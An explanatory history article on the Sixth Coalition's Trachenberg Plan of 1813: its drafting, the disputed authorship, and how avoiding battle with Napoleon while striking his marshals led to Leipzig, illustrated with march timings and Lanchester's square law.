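# The Trachenberg Plan and how the Sixth Coalition defeated Napoleon in 1813

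## Europe in the summer of 1813 and Napoleon's way of winning

The Trachenberg Plan was the set of rules under which the armies of the Sixth Coalition fought Napoleon in Germany in the autumn of 1813. Whichever army he attacked in person was to retreat, while the others advanced against his flanks, his supply lines and the forces he had left under his marshals. The coalition was an alliance of Russia, Prussia, Britain, Sweden and, from August 1813, Austria. Historians usually call its members the Allies. Russia, Prussia and Sweden agreed on a first version of the plan, the Trachenberg Protocol, on 12 July at Trachenberg castle in Silesia, during a summer truce. In October the Allies beat Napoleon at Leipzig, in the largest battle Europe had yet seen, and he retreated behind the Rhine.

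Napoleon had been Emperor of the French since 1804. By 1812 he had defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia, and most of the smaller German states belonged to the Confederation of the Rhine, a league under his protection. The Trachenberg Plan's unusual rule against fighting Napoleon himself is hard to understand without knowing how he usually won.

### How Napoleon fought a campaign

In the mid-eighteenth century, a European army marched as a single mass, generally along one road, and drew its food from depots it could not leave far behind. Wasson points out in *The Development of The Corps D'Armée And Its Impact on Napoleonic Warfare* that such an army moved slowly and that its opponent could easily guess where it was going. A general who did not want a battle could usually avoid one.

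From 1800 onwards, Napoleon divided his army permanently into corps. A corps was a small army of roughly 15,000 to 30,000 men, with two to four infantry divisions and its own cavalry and artillery. It could hold its ground against a whole enemy army for about a day, and the rest of Napoleon's method depended on this.

Napoleon opened a campaign with his corps marching on parallel roads, a day or two from one another. Spread out like this, they could live off the country. They also covered a front of up to 120 miles, so the enemy could not tell where the main attack would come and tended to scatter his troops to guard every road. Napoleon did not need to know exactly where the enemy was, because sooner or later one corps would run into the enemy army, attack it and pin it. The neighbouring corps then converged on the fighting, as their commanders had standing instructions to march towards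 the sound of the guns unless ordered otherwise.

By this time the enemy had committed his troops along the whole line. Napoleon then sent his reserve against the weakest point, at a moment he chose. The foreword to *Napoleon at Work*, a study of his methods of command, calls this the "formidable and decisive blow". Finally, the cavalry pursued the beaten army to stop it from re-forming. In October 1806, when Napoleon discovered the Prussians on his left flank, he brought 145,500 men within reach of them in 24 hours, and the pursuit that followed did as much damage as the battle. By Wasson's count, he took Berlin and all but destroyed the Prussian army within 33 days.

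Pursuit mattered because Napoleon wanted short wars, and a beaten army that got away could fight again the next month. Lentz (2019) describes two forms of his manoeuvre: a march round the enemy to reach its rear and, against a more numerous enemy, a thrust into the middle to separate its forces. Both were meant to produce a decisive battle, which Leggiere (2003), in *From Berlin to Leipzig*, defines as one that leaves the loser unable to continue the war.

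Wasson writes that the corps system gave Napoleon a clear advantage "until at least 1807". Kuehn (1998) writes in *Operational Art and the 1813 Campaign in Germany* that by 1813 both sides had organised their armies in corps and divisions on the French model, and that it had become rare for a single day's battle to destroy a field army. But the Allies still had no one who could handle the system as well as Napoleon.

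### Interior lines and the coalition of 1805

The thrust into the middle relied on interior lines, a position between several enemies from which an army can reach each of them sooner than they can reach one another. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served on the staff of one of Napoleon's marshals, defined the term by time in *The Art of War*, writing that the general in the middle can use his whole force before the enemy can put a greater force against it.

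Suppose Napoleon has 150,000 men at a crossroads, and two enemy armies of 100,000 each stand two days' march away on opposite sides. Together they outnumber him four to three. But he can reach either army in two days, while the other would need four days to join it, even if it set out when he did. That gives him two days to fight one army while outnumbering it three to two. If he wins in that time, he can turn and fight the other, again with superior numbers.

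Coalitions were especially vulnerable to this, because their members often differed over when to fight as well as where. In the autumn of 1805 Napoleon was at war with Austria, Russia and Britain. On 3 November Prussia signed a treaty with Russia, promising to join the war with 180,000 men if Napoleon did not accept a set of demands within four weeks. On 2 December, before the Prussian envoy had delivered the ultimatum, Napoleon beat the combined Austrian and Russian army at Austerlitz in Moravia. Austria made peace, the Russians went home, and the envoy signed a treaty that, in Leggiere's judgement, turned Prussia into a French satellite. When Prussia went to war the following autumn, the Austrians stayed out and the Russians were still on their way, and Prussia lost 165,000 men in a little over a month.

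### The theatre of war

Most of the fighting of 1813 took place in and around Saxony, a German kingdom whose ruler sided with Napoleon. Napoleon made its capital, Dresden, his main base for the autumn. Dresden lies on the Elbe, a day or two's march north of the mountains on the Bohemian border. From there the river runs north-west past Torgau, Wittenberg and Magdeburg to Hamburg and the North Sea. By the summer the French held all five cities, so Napoleon could cross the river at any of them, while an enemy had to find or build a bridge elsewhere.

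Berlin, the Prussian capital, lies about 165 km north of Dresden, perhaps a week's march. Silesia, then a Prussian province, lies to the east, beyond the rivers Spree, Neisse, Bober and Katzbach. Bohemia, across the mountains to the south, belonged to Austria. Leipzig is about 100 km west-north-west of Dresden, on the road back to France, so an enemy holding it could cut Napoleon off from home. Much further east, French garrisons still held fortresses on the Oder and the Vistula, as far away as Danzig, months after the Russians had marched past them.

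### The spring campaign

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with nearly 600,000 men and 1,300 guns. Leggiere estimates that 93,000 men and 250 guns came back. Prussia, which had been forced to supply a corps for the invasion, signed an alliance with Russia on 28 February 1813 and declared war on France in March. Austria stayed neutral, armed itself and offered to mediate.

Napoleon built another army in a little over four months. By the end of April he had 202,000 men in Germany, more than half of them French conscripts or raw recruits from his satellite states. He had also replaced most of the guns, but he could not replace the about 180,000 horses that had died in Russia. Without enough cavalry, he had trouble finding enemy armies and more trouble pursuing them.

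The battle of Lützen, on 2 May, showed both problems. The Russians and Prussians, advancing through Saxony, surprised Marshal Michel Ney's corps south of the town. Ney's men held on, as a corps was supposed to, until Napoleon arrived with the bulk of the army, about 110,000 men against 73,000. The Allies had to retreat, but by Kuehn's figures the French had lost at least 20,000 men and the Allies 16,000. When the French tried to pursue, a cavalry charge led by the Prussian general Gebhard Leberecht von Blücher stopped them.

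The Allies fell back across the Elbe and turned to fight again at Bautzen, about 50 km east of Dresden, partly to show Austria, a possible ally, that Lützen had not broken them. Napoleon attacked their front on 20 May. Ney, who now had some 80,000 men, was to come down from the north behind the Allied right and cut off their retreat, which he nearly did on 21 May.

Historians disagree about what went wrong. Kuehn thinks that Ney bungled the attack itself. Leggiere traces the failure to the week before, when Napoleon had sent Ney north to threaten Berlin and then wanted part of that force back for the battle. His orders were unclear, Ney turned his entire army south, and a corps of about 25,000 men was too far away to arrive in time. The French general Pelet, who wrote about the campaign in the 1820s, denied any such confusion and called the march a masterpiece. Leggiere's version seems better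 supported, since Napoleon's letters of mid-May discuss the Berlin operation. The Allies escaped, having lost an estimated 11,000 to 20,000 men to the French army's 20,000 to 25,000. Five days later, at Haynau in Silesia, the retreating Allies ambushed a French infantry division and effectively wiped it out.

Napoleon had won twice in three weeks and driven his enemies back some 300 km, but neither victory was strictly decisive. He had found the enemy, pinned them and brought superior numbers against them. However, the enveloping force attacked badly at Bautzen, and after both battles he had too little cavalry for the pursuit.

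### The armistice

On 4 June, at Pläswitz in Silesia, the two sides agreed to a truce. They later extended it, and fighting did not resume until 17 August.

The Allies badly needed the armistice. They had retreated into a corner of Silesia and were quarrelling over which way to go. In *The War of Liberation, Spring 1813*, Leggiere (2015) argues that the Russians were weary of the war, the Prussians were impatient to fight it, and the alliance nearly broke up before the armistice saved it.

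Napoleon said he agreed to the armistice because he lacked cavalry and because of Austria's hostile attitude. His army was also worn out, with nearly 90,000 men on the sick list in the first week of June. Kuehn adds a cause that most accounts give little attention. Since March, Cossacks and German volunteers had been raiding far behind the French front, and he cites an estimate that about 5,000 raiders drew off some 53,000 French troops. Much of the scarce cavalry was guarding the lower Elbe and the rear when Napoleon wanted it for pursuit. On 7 June, one raiding column was about to seize Leipzig and its stores when it learned that the armistice was already three days old.

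Napoleon used the ten weeks to rest and resupply his troops, and by August he had roughly twice as many men in the field as at the end of April.

The Allies, though, had more to gain from the truce. August von Gneisenau, a leading Prussian staff officer, listed what they had to do before they could fight again. A new Russian army forming in Poland had to join them. The Prussians had to fill their regular regiments, repair fortresses, secure crossings over the Oder, collect food, and obtain weapons from Britain and Austria. Above all, they had to arm and train the Landwehr, the conscript militia, which by August added about 120,000 men and doubled the Prussian army. The truce also gave diplomats time to arrange British subsidies and bring in Austria, and generals time to argue about a common plan, which they had lacked in the spring.

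Leggiere considers the armistice a diplomatic disaster for Napoleon, but it is less clear that Napoleon could have ended the war by pressing on in June. Leggiere thinks the rivers in the Allies' path would eventually have let Napoleon catch them in Saxony or Silesia. But he also allows that they might have escaped behind the Vistula, gathered the troops besieging the fortresses there, and left Napoleon still at war and several hundred kilometres further from France.

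### The commanders and the dates

When the fighting resumed, Napoleon stood at Dresden with Allied armies to the north, east and south of him. He had interior lines again, on a larger scale than in 1805. These were the men who mattered most in what followed:

- Prince Karl Philipp Schwarzenberg, an Austrian aged forty-two, was the Allied commander-in-chief and led the Army of Bohemia, the main army, in the south. Joseph Radetzky was his chief of staff.
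- Blücher, now seventy and very aggressive, led the Russians and Prussians of the Army of Silesia, with Gneisenau as his chief of staff.
- Bernadotte, a former marshal of Napoleon and since 1810 Crown Prince of Sweden, led the Army of the North near Berlin.
- Friedrich Wilhelm von Bülow, who had beaten a French attempt on Berlin at Luckau on the day of the armistice, commanded a Prussian corps under Bernadotte.
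- Tsar Alexander I of Russia and King Frederick William III of Prussia travelled with the Army of Bohemia.
- On the French side, Marshal Nicolas Oudinot, the loser at Luckau, led the first autumn march on Berlin, and Ney led the next.
- Marshal Jacques Macdonald commanded the army that Napoleon left facing Blücher.
- Marshal Louis Davout, one of the ablest of the marshals, spent the campaign at Hamburg, far from the main fighting.
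- General Dominique Vandamme commanded the corps that pursued the Army of Bohemia into the mountains after the battle of Dresden.

| Date (1813) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–12 July | Alexander, Frederick William and Bernadotte meet at Trachenberg and agree on the Trachenberg Protocol |
| 12 August | Austria joins the Coalition |
| 17–22 August | Fighting resumes; Napoleon marches against Blücher in Silesia, and Blücher retreats |
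| 23 August | Großbeeren: the Army of the North defeats Oudinot just south of Berlin |
| 26 August | Katzbach: Blücher defeats Macdonald in Silesia |
| 26–27 August | Dresden: Napoleon defeats the Army of Bohemia |
| 27 August | Hagelberg: a mostly Landwehr brigade routs a French division south-west of Berlin |
| 30 August | Kulm: the Allies trap Vandamme's corps on the Bohemian side of the mountains and capture him |
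| 6 September | Dennewitz: the Army of the North defeats Ney |
| 10 September | Napoleon confronts part of the Army of Bohemia near Teplitz and does not attack |
| Early October | The Armies of Silesia and of the North cross the Elbe and join forces |
| 9 October | Napoleon reaches Düben, north of Leipzig, with 150,000 men; both armies avoid him |
| 16–19 October | Leipzig: the Allied armies converge and defeat Napoleon |

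## How the plan was drawn up and who wrote it

When the armistice began on 4 June, the Allies had not agreed on how to fight Napoleon. By the third week of July they had a strategy, which came from two documents, the Trachenberg Protocol and a plan by Radetzky that the Austrians had been working on while still officially neutral. The documents differ on the order to refuse battle with Napoleon, which is what the Trachenberg Plan is best known for, and some of the old argument over who invented the plan comes from confusing them.

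### What the Allies had learned

The Russians and Prussians had worked together unusually well in the spring but still lost both major battles. According to *Trachenberg and Reichenbach* (2015), a chapter on that summer's planning, their leaders knew that five earlier coalitions against France had failed and concluded that cooperation would not be enough without an unconventional plan.

The allies had some idea of what to try, because their successes that spring had come where Napoleon was absent: at Luckau, in the ambush at Haynau, and in the raids far behind the French front.

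The Russians also remembered 1812. Their commander at the start of the invasion, Mikhail Barclay de Tolly, was badly outnumbered and retreated from the frontier for two months. When the Russians finally made a stand at Borodino, near Moscow, Napoleon had only about 130,000 men with him. The Russians lost the battle and then the city, and they never won a decisive victory over Napoleon in person during the campaign, yet by December he had hardly any army left. Not everyone yet accepted retreat as a doctrine, since many Russian officers had thought it shameful and Alexander had replaced Barclay before Borodino.

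In 1812 Bernadotte was among those who advised Alexander to avoid pitched battles, keep retreating and draw out the war. Barclay was already doing this when the Tsar and Bernadotte met at Åbo in Finland that August, so the retreat was hardly Bernadotte's idea. But Alexander had now heard the case for it from a man who had served under Napoleon for years.

Schwarzenberg had seen the same campaign from the other side, as commander of the Austrian corps in Napoleon's invasion of Russia. According to the historian Alan Sked's *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, the corps covered 2,800 km and lost over half its strength. Austria had also learned from the war of 1809. Its army beat Napoleon at Aspern, outside Vienna, in May, but about six weeks later he beat it at Wagram and won the war. Napoleon then limited the Austrian army to 150,000 men. Radetzky got round the limit by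 keeping on officers and sergeants who could train a larger army later, and by the end of August 1813 Austria had 479,000 men under arms. Many were new recruits, and it would have been hard to raise such an army again after another defeat like Wagram.

The plan called for the other armies to advance while one retreated. This addressed the failure of 1805 and 1806, when Napoleon defeated one opponent before the next was ready. Alexander had experienced this himself at Austerlitz, a defeat Sked blames on him because he insisted on fighting before reinforcements had arrived.

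According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, another mistake Napoleon's opponents had often made was to make a place their objective instead of his army. The planners of 1813 targeted the French army. They also decided to watch French-held fortresses without besieging them, much as the Russians had done when they marched past Danzig and the Oder fortresses that winter.

Historians have to infer most of these links between experience and rule. The dates of the drafting are firmer.

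### From June to Reichenbach

The Allied staffs were talking to the Austrians well before Trachenberg. Karl von Toll, a Baltic German general in Russian service, met Schwarzenberg at Gitschin in Bohemia in June. On 17 June he reported on the talks to Gerhard von Scharnhorst, the Prussian army reformer, and doubted that the Allies could settle a useful plan until they knew where the French would be and in what strength. Scharnhorst was in Prague, dying of a wound from Lützen. Sked writes that Radetzky explained his ideas to Scharnhorst there and that Scharnhorst agreed. If so, Radetzky had the outline of his plan by 28 June, when Scharnhorst died.

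Radetzky submitted a draft to Schwarzenberg on 7 July. Two days later Alexander, Frederick William and Bernadotte met at Trachenberg. Count Stadion, an Austrian diplomat, had met the Allied leaders there before the formal talks began, but no Austrian took part in the discussions of strategy. On 12 July the three leaders agreed on the Protocol, and Emperor Francis I of Austria approved Radetzky's draft the same day.

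Sked's account of what happened next relies mainly on Rudolf von Friederich, who headed the historical section of the Prussian General Staff and in the early 1900s wrote a detailed history of the autumn campaign. When the Protocol reached Austrian headquarters, Radetzky read it and altered his own plan only in points Friederich considered inessential. Colonel Latour of the Austrian staff then took the revised plan to Reichenbach, the Allied headquarters in Silesia, where Alexander and the Prussians accepted it "without debate". History of War dates their agreement to 19 July.

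However, History of War says the Austrians received the Protocol, disliked the risk of a battle with Napoleon, and insisted on changing the text so that all three armies would avoid one. The dates favour Sked. Francis approved an Austrian draft on the day the others finished the Protocol, so Radetzky cannot have begun by amending their text. But he did see the Protocol before the final version of his plan went to Reichenbach. No one has found the original of his plan, so how small his changes were cannot be checked.

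Russia and Prussia accepted Austria's plan before Austria had joined the war, apparently without argument. According to Friederich, they needed Austria too much to put military obstacles in its way. Gustav Roloff, who studied the planning in the 1890s, thought they would have done almost anything to accommodate the Austrians. Neither man knew of any papers from the talks at Reichenbach, so both concluded that the talks were short and oral. That is plausible, but the papers may have been lost.

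The Allies drew up the plan before their defeat at Dresden, though some accounts wrongly present it as a response to that defeat. Napoleon won at Dresden on 26–27 August, more than six weeks after the Protocol and more than five after Reichenbach. The mistake may come from what the Allies did after the battle. On 4 September Radetzky wrote a paper on future operations which, according to Theatrum Belli's *Leipzig 1813*, critically reviewed Dresden and the other recent battles. A few days later, during their talks at Teplitz, the Allies confirmed the plan, which they had already been fighting under for three weeks.

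### The clauses of the Protocol

George Cathcart, a British officer who was with the main Allied army, printed the French text of the Protocol in an appendix to *The War in Russia and Germany, in 1812 and 1813* (1850). Friederich later printed it in German. The plan is aggressive, though some people know it only as a scheme for avoiding Napoleon. All the Allied armies were to take the offensive and meet at the enemy's camp. Any force on Napoleon's flank was to attack his communications.

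The rest of the Protocol gave each army its task:

- The Army of Bohemia, which the Allies expected Napoleon to attack first, was to take up a central position from which it could move against him wherever he went. About 100,000 Russians and Prussians were to join it from Silesia just before the armistice ended. It could then advance into Saxony or Silesia, or move towards the Danube, which History of War takes to mean a retreat.
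- Bernadotte was to leave 15,000 to 20,000 men facing the French and the Danes near Hamburg and Lübeck. He was to assemble nearly 70,000 more around Treuenbrietzen, south-west of Berlin, cross the Elbe between Torgau and Magdeburg, and march straight for Leipzig.
- The army left in Silesia was to follow the French if they fell back to the Elbe, but it was not to risk a major battle unless it had a very strong position. At the Elbe it was to join Bernadotte or, if it could not reach him, Schwarzenberg.

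Two further clauses dealt with an attack by Napoleon. If he marched into Bohemia, Bernadotte was to come south as fast as he could and attack Napoleon's rear. If he marched north against Bernadotte, the other two armies were to move against Napoleon's communications and try to make him fight superior numbers.

Sked reads the Protocol as calling on only one army, Blücher's, to withdraw if Napoleon challenged it, and says that Radetzky extended this to all three. The Protocol did single out the army in Silesia for caution, but the clause restricted when it could fight a major battle and did not order it to retreat. The Protocol placed no such restriction on the other two armies. If Napoleon attacked one of them, it laid down what everyone else should do, but not what the army under attack should do until help arrived. With Napoleon two days away and the nearest friendly army a week away, that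 was a serious omission. Sked is right that the general rule of retreat was not in the Protocol, but the gap Radetzky filled was, if anything, slightly larger than Sked suggests.

By the time fighting resumed, Blücher's orders in Silesia had become more explicit. Cathcart writes that he was to avoid a general battle and retreat from superior numbers, while keeping the enemy constantly busy.

Even people close to the talks did not agree on what the Protocol required. Count Henckel von Donnersmarck, the adjutant who accompanied Frederick William to Trachenberg, described a much more cautious task for Bernadotte than crossing the Elbe at once and making for Leipzig. In his account, Bernadotte was to keep Berlin and as much as possible of the surrounding province free of the enemy, and only then besiege Wittenberg. Either Henckel misremembered, or the leaders had said things to one another that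 did not go into the text.

Another weakness of the Protocol was that it assumed Napoleon would attack and had no clause for what to do if he waited.

### Radetzky's plan

The closest text to Radetzky's lost one is a plan for the invasion of France, drawn up the following winter, which Theodor von Bernhardi printed in the fourth volume of his life of Toll. Under this plan, among other things, the Allies were to fight only when the enemy had divided his forces or the Allies were clearly superior. They were to avoid battle when his forces were united and directed towards the points they were threatening. If he turned his whole force against one army, that army was to retreat while the others advanced energetically. All the armies were to meet at the enemy's headquarters.

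Sked thinks the later plan "obviously copies" the earlier one. It probably preserves the main rules, since it fits Friederich's account of what Radetzky wanted. But someone drew it up after Leipzig, knowing how the autumn had turned out. Its clause about meeting at the enemy's headquarters also closely resembles the Protocol's clause about the enemy's camp. Radetzky may have had the idea independently or taken it from the Protocol. So the later plan is decent evidence for what the Allies had agreed by the end of 1813, but weaker evidence for what Radetzky wrote on 7 July.

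The same caution applies to the six-point summary in Theatrum Belli, which is based on Bruno Colson's history of the battle of Leipzig. Its last three points match the three clauses above almost exactly, and in the same order, so they may well come from the same text. If they do, they are not independent evidence of what the original contained.

According to Friederich, Radetzky wanted to divide the French, disturb them constantly, refuse battle when they were stronger and attack hard when they were weaker. He would unite the Allied armies for a major battle only after they had formed a semicircle around the French on both banks of the Elbe, and after marches, hunger and smaller defeats had left Napoleon outnumbered. Friederich disliked this strategy and thought the Protocol was the better plan, as most Prussian critics did.

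| Situation | Trachenberg Protocol | Radetzky's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon attacks the Army of Silesia | It avoids a major battle unless its position is very strong | It retreats; the other two attack his flanks and rear |
| Napoleon attacks the Army of Bohemia | Bernadotte marches against his rear; no rule for the army under attack | The same rule: retreat, while the other two advance |
| Napoleon attacks the Army of the North | The other two move against his communications; no rule for the army under attack | The same rule again |
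| A marshal is alone with part of the French army | No separate rule | The nearest army attacks if it is clearly stronger |
| Timing of the main battle | As soon as the armies can converge on the enemy's camp | After attrition has weakened the French |

The clauses that Bernhardi printed base the Allies' movements on whether the enemy's forces are united and who has more men, and do not mention Napoleon in person. Cathcart describes Blücher's orders in the same terms. In practice, this often had the same effect as a rule about Napoleon himself, because he took the Guard and much of the cavalry with him, and the largest concentration of French troops was usually wherever he was. But the clauses allowed the Allies to fight Napoleon once they had enough men, and they were supposed to do so in the end. They were also supposed to retreat from a marshal who had gathered a stronger army.

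The Allies seem to have kept the Protocol's distribution of troops and its common objective, and taken their rule for meeting Napoleon from Radetzky, so it makes sense to speak of a combined Trachenberg Plan. Sked insists instead that they adopted Radetzky's plan and not the Protocol, and that everyone who mattered knew the difference. As evidence he quotes a letter of 10 August in which Barclay, by then the Russian commander-in-chief, told Blücher that a combined Russian and Prussian army would march into Bohemia. Barclay cited both the Trachenberg plan and the operations plan that the Austrian court had drawn up later. The letter shows that he knew of two documents, but it would be strange to cite both if one had simply replaced the other.

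### The claims to authorship

Radetzky has the strongest claim to having devised the general rule of retreat. Schwarzenberg had his draft before the Trachenberg talks began, and the Austrian emperor approved it before anyone in Austria could have studied the Protocol. On 4 September, when the campaign was far from won, Radetzky wrote that events had already proved the plan's excellence. Ten days later he defended keeping the armies apart, arguing that together they would be "a helpless colossus".

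Sked is not neutral. He has written a biography of Radetzky, wants to restore Austria's share of the credit, and draws on notes that Radetzky wrote after the war. But the account of the drafting comes largely from Friederich, a Prussian who thought the plan old-fashioned and had no obvious reason to give an Austrian too much credit.

Bernadotte later claimed the plan for himself, and Theatrum Belli credits it to him and Radetzky. He certainly helped to settle the Protocol, and his advice to Alexander in 1812 was similar in spirit to the rule of retreat. A collection of his orders published in Stockholm in 1838 includes a conversation from the summer of 1813 in which he said he hoped to avoid defeat by never accepting an unequal fight. No one knows who recorded the conversation or had it published, but it agrees with what he told others at the time. Still, he is more likely to have influenced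 the general idea than to have written the rule, because it would be odd if he had drafted a Protocol that contained no general rule of retreat and sent his own army straight across the Elbe.

The case for Toll as the plan's author rests on his part in the talks. He was negotiating with the Austrians by mid-June, earlier than any dated draft by Radetzky, and Bernhardi used his papers to write a biography of him in several volumes. Radetzky recalled working out the operations with Toll in July, but said that Toll had wanted to advance towards the middle Rhine until Radetzky showed him the advantages of a more southerly route into France. This is Radetzky's own account of an argument he says he won, and it concerns the route to Paris more than the rule for meeting Napoleon. Toll probably did a good deal to bring the two sides' ideas together, but his letter of 17 June suggests that he did not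 yet have a finished plan.

Hermann von Boyen, Bülow's chief of staff, has a weaker claim, though History of War lists him among those who later said the idea was theirs. One of his papers survives from 11 July, the day before the leaders settled the Protocol. It deals with the ways the French might attack the army covering Berlin, including an attack from several directions at once and a march to the Oder. It is careful staff work, but on a narrower subject.

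German historians of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries often gave the credit to Gneisenau. Heinrich von Treitschke, the most influential of them, wrote that all the great decisions of the alliance came from Blücher's army. Sked counters with a letter of January 1814 in which Gneisenau told Radetzky that he would give up his own ideas if Radetzky opposed them. A courteous letter between staff officers is weak evidence of who had written what six months earlier. But Treitschke's claim has little to do with the July texts and is mainly about the march to Leipzig in October, when Blücher's headquarters did push the other armies forward.

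Jean Victor Moreau's advice is the best-known statement of the plan. Moreau had been one of the French Republic's leading generals and Napoleon's rival, and had lived in exile in the United States for several years before Alexander invited him to Europe as an adviser. "Expect a defeat whenever the Emperor attacks in person," he told the Allies. He advised them to attack Napoleon's lieutenants whenever they could and, after beating them, to gather all their forces against Napoleon and give him no rest.

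Moreau's advice is an excellent summary of the plan, but it came too late to be the source. He landed at Gothenburg in Sweden on 26 July, a week after the agreement at Reichenbach, and did not reach Allied headquarters until August. Unless he had sent the same advice ahead by letter, he was describing a policy the Allies had already chosen. He also disagreed with part of it. In the conversation published in 1838, he urged Bernadotte not to follow the Protocol, because an advance would leave the Army of the North dangerously exposed, and warned that he expected Bernadotte to be beaten.

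The dates also rule out Jomini, whom Theatrum Belli includes among the officers who worked on the plan. He was still Ney's chief of staff in July 1813 and did not go over to the Allies until mid-August.

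## Why refusing battle could work

In the earlier example of interior lines, Napoleon had two days to fight one army before the other could arrive. Those two days help him only if the first army stands and fights. If it retreats as fast as he advances, he spends them marching, and the other army reaches the crossroads he started from before he has beaten either one. The Trachenberg Plan applied this idea to three armies.

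### The rule for one commander

No Allied paper sets out the rules in quite this form, but a commander who followed the plan had to ask three questions:

1. Is Napoleon in front of me with his main force? If so, retreat, stay in contact with his advance guard and warn the other two armies.
2. If he is elsewhere, is the French force in front of me clearly weaker than mine? If so, attack it. Otherwise keep it busy and avoid a major battle.
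3. What are the other two armies doing? If Napoleon is driving one of them back, advance against his flank, his supply lines or the nearest marshal. If all three armies are close enough to fight together and outnumber him, stop retreating and join the attack.

*Napoleon's Last Campaign in Germany, 1813* (Petre, 1912) summarises a November 1813 memorandum in which Schwarzenberg explained the purpose of the advance. Threatening Napoleon's communications would force him either to detach troops, which left him fewer men for his own battle and exposed another subordinate, or to hurry back with his main army and let the retreating army go.

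The plan exploited the fact that Napoleon could be in only one place. In earlier campaigns he had usually led a single army of moderate size, which he could direct himself. In 1813 his forces stretched from Hamburg to Silesia, and he had to give marshals whole armies to command. Petre thinks Napoleon's centralised system broke down because most of the marshals were used to carrying out his orders and could not manage without them. Messman (2020) argues more broadly that Napoleon personally managed administration, diplomacy and his armies, and that war on this scale showed the limits of what one man could do.

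Marshal Auguste de Marmont saw the danger before the fighting resumed and objected to Napoleon's plan to divide his forces. He feared that on the day Napoleon thought he had won a decisive battle, he might learn that he had lost two others. On 22 August Napoleon himself complained that his generals had little confidence and that the enemy's forces seemed large to them wherever he was absent.

The Allies had three armies in the field, and Napoleon could face only one at a time. The Guard went with him, so his marshals had to face the other two armies without it.

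### A march to Silesia and back

Suppose Napoleon is at Dresden, the Army of Silesia is on the river Bober near Bunzlau, and the Army of Bohemia is camped south of the mountains. Petre puts Bunzlau six marches from Dresden and Liegnitz, which is further east, eight marches away. An ordinary march was about 24 km.

The Army of Bohemia's pace can be roughly estimated from its actual advance in August. Its leading troops drove back the French outposts near the border on 22 August, and the Allied monarchs were on the heights above Dresden on the morning of the 25th. In the example, the army takes two days to learn that Napoleon has left, two to reach the border and three more to reach Dresden.

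| Day | Napoleon | Army of Silesia | Army of Bohemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves Dresden | On the Bober | South of the mountains |
| 2 | Reaches Bautzen | Hears that he is coming | Hears that he has left and starts north |
| 4 | Reaches Görlitz | Starts to retreat | Crosses the border; a French rider leaves with the news |
| 6 | Reaches Bunzlau; the rider finds him | Near Liegnitz, two marches away | One day from Dresden |
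| 7 | On the way back | Turns to follow him | Reaches Dresden |
| 9 | Back at Dresden by forced marches | Faces only the troops he left behind | Has had two days to attack |
| 12 | Back at Dresden at the ordinary pace | Faces only the troops he left behind | Has had five days to attack |

The forced march is realistic, since the Guard covered 90 miles (about 145 km) in 72 hours in August. Napoleon kept the roads for his guns and wagons, so the men marched across country alongside the roads. But this was roughly twice the ordinary pace, and the soldiers then had to fight.

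Pursuing the Army of Silesia as far as Liegnitz would make things worse for Napoleon, adding two days to his march out and one or two to his return. He might catch the retreating army if it had to wait at a river crossing, but he was still short of the cavalry that had made his earlier pursuits effective.

In this example, the Allies can take Dresden in two days only if the garrison is weak and the Army of Bohemia attacks promptly, which it failed to do in August. If the city holds out, the Allies have avoided a defeat and tired the French, but Napoleon keeps his base.

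On 12 August Napoleon wrote to Ney and Marmont that he would have liked to take up a position at Liegnitz or Bunzlau, but that the Allies might cut him off from Dresden there. He chose to gather his main army between Görlitz and Bautzen, which were four and two marches from Dresden, and hoped to fight near Bautzen. The next day he sent two corps forward to the Katzbach after all, with two more behind them on the Bober. He gave no reason, but Petre guesses that he worried the Army of Silesia would slip away to the north-west, between him and the Oder. He could not go after that army without exposing Dresden, but it was free to move if he stayed near the city.

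### Numbers, quality and the order of battles

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple mathematical model of battle losses. It helps explain why the choice of which armies fight each other, and in what order, matters so much.

Let A be the number of men still fighting in one army at time t, and B the number in the other. Let α be the number of enemies that one man in the first army puts out of action in an hour, and β the number that one man in the second army does. Each army then loses men at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective they are:

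dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle:

αA² − βB² = constant

In this model, an army's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. This is Lanchester's square law.

If an Allied army of 100,000 fights a marshal with 80,000 men of equal quality (α = β) until one side is wiped out, the Allies win with 60,000 men left, because 100,000² − 80,000² = 60,000².

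If the same Allied army meets Napoleon with 120,000 men, each 1.5 times as effective as an Allied soldier, then α = 1 and β = 1.5. The Allies have a strength of 10 billion and Napoleon has 21.6 billion, so he destroys their army and has about 88,000 men left. The factor of 1.5 is invented for the example and does not come from historians' statistical estimates of his skill.

It matters a great deal whether the Allied armies fight Napoleon separately or together. If a second Allied army of 100,000 then attacks his remaining 88,000 men, he destroys that one too and has about 33,000 left. But if the two Allied armies fight him together, they have a strength of 40 billion against his 21.6 billion and win with about 136,000 men left. Attrition also helps the Allies. If hunger, sickness and marching reduce his 120,000 men to 80,000 before the battle, his strength falls by more than half, and a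 single Allied army of 100,000 can narrowly beat him.

This model is only an illustration, and no battle of 1813 was fought to annihilation. According to the website Napoleon Empire, the Allies lost around 38,000 of 180,000 men at Dresden, including prisoners, so about four in five got away. Fighting Napoleon at the wrong time was therefore much less damaging than in the model, and the Allies could survive a serious mistake.

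The square law also assumes that every soldier can fire at the enemy and that both sides can concentrate their fire. In 1813 most infantry carried short-range smoothbore muskets, and many men stood in reserve. Lanchester had another law for fighting in which each man can engage only one opponent at a time, where strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, without the square. Under that law the two Allied armies beat Napoleon and have 20,000 men left, whether they fight him together or one after the other. Napoleonic battles probably fell somewhere between the two laws. Kuehn considers artillery the real killer on these battlefields, and commanders could mass their guns against one part of a line, which made concentration more valuable.

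Fighting together had great advantages, but combining the Allied armies from the start would have caused problems. One enormous army would have been very hard to feed and move, and Napoleon could have confronted all of it in person. While the armies were apart, two of them could fight without facing him. They had to come together only for the final battle, preferably after he had lost many men elsewhere. Petre, following Friederich, criticises the Allies' caution. He thinks they were still influenced by eighteenth-century ideas, feared a general advance that would lead to a great battle, and could at first achieve only partial results. He has a point, since the Allies could not drive Napoleon out of Germany just by avoiding defeat.

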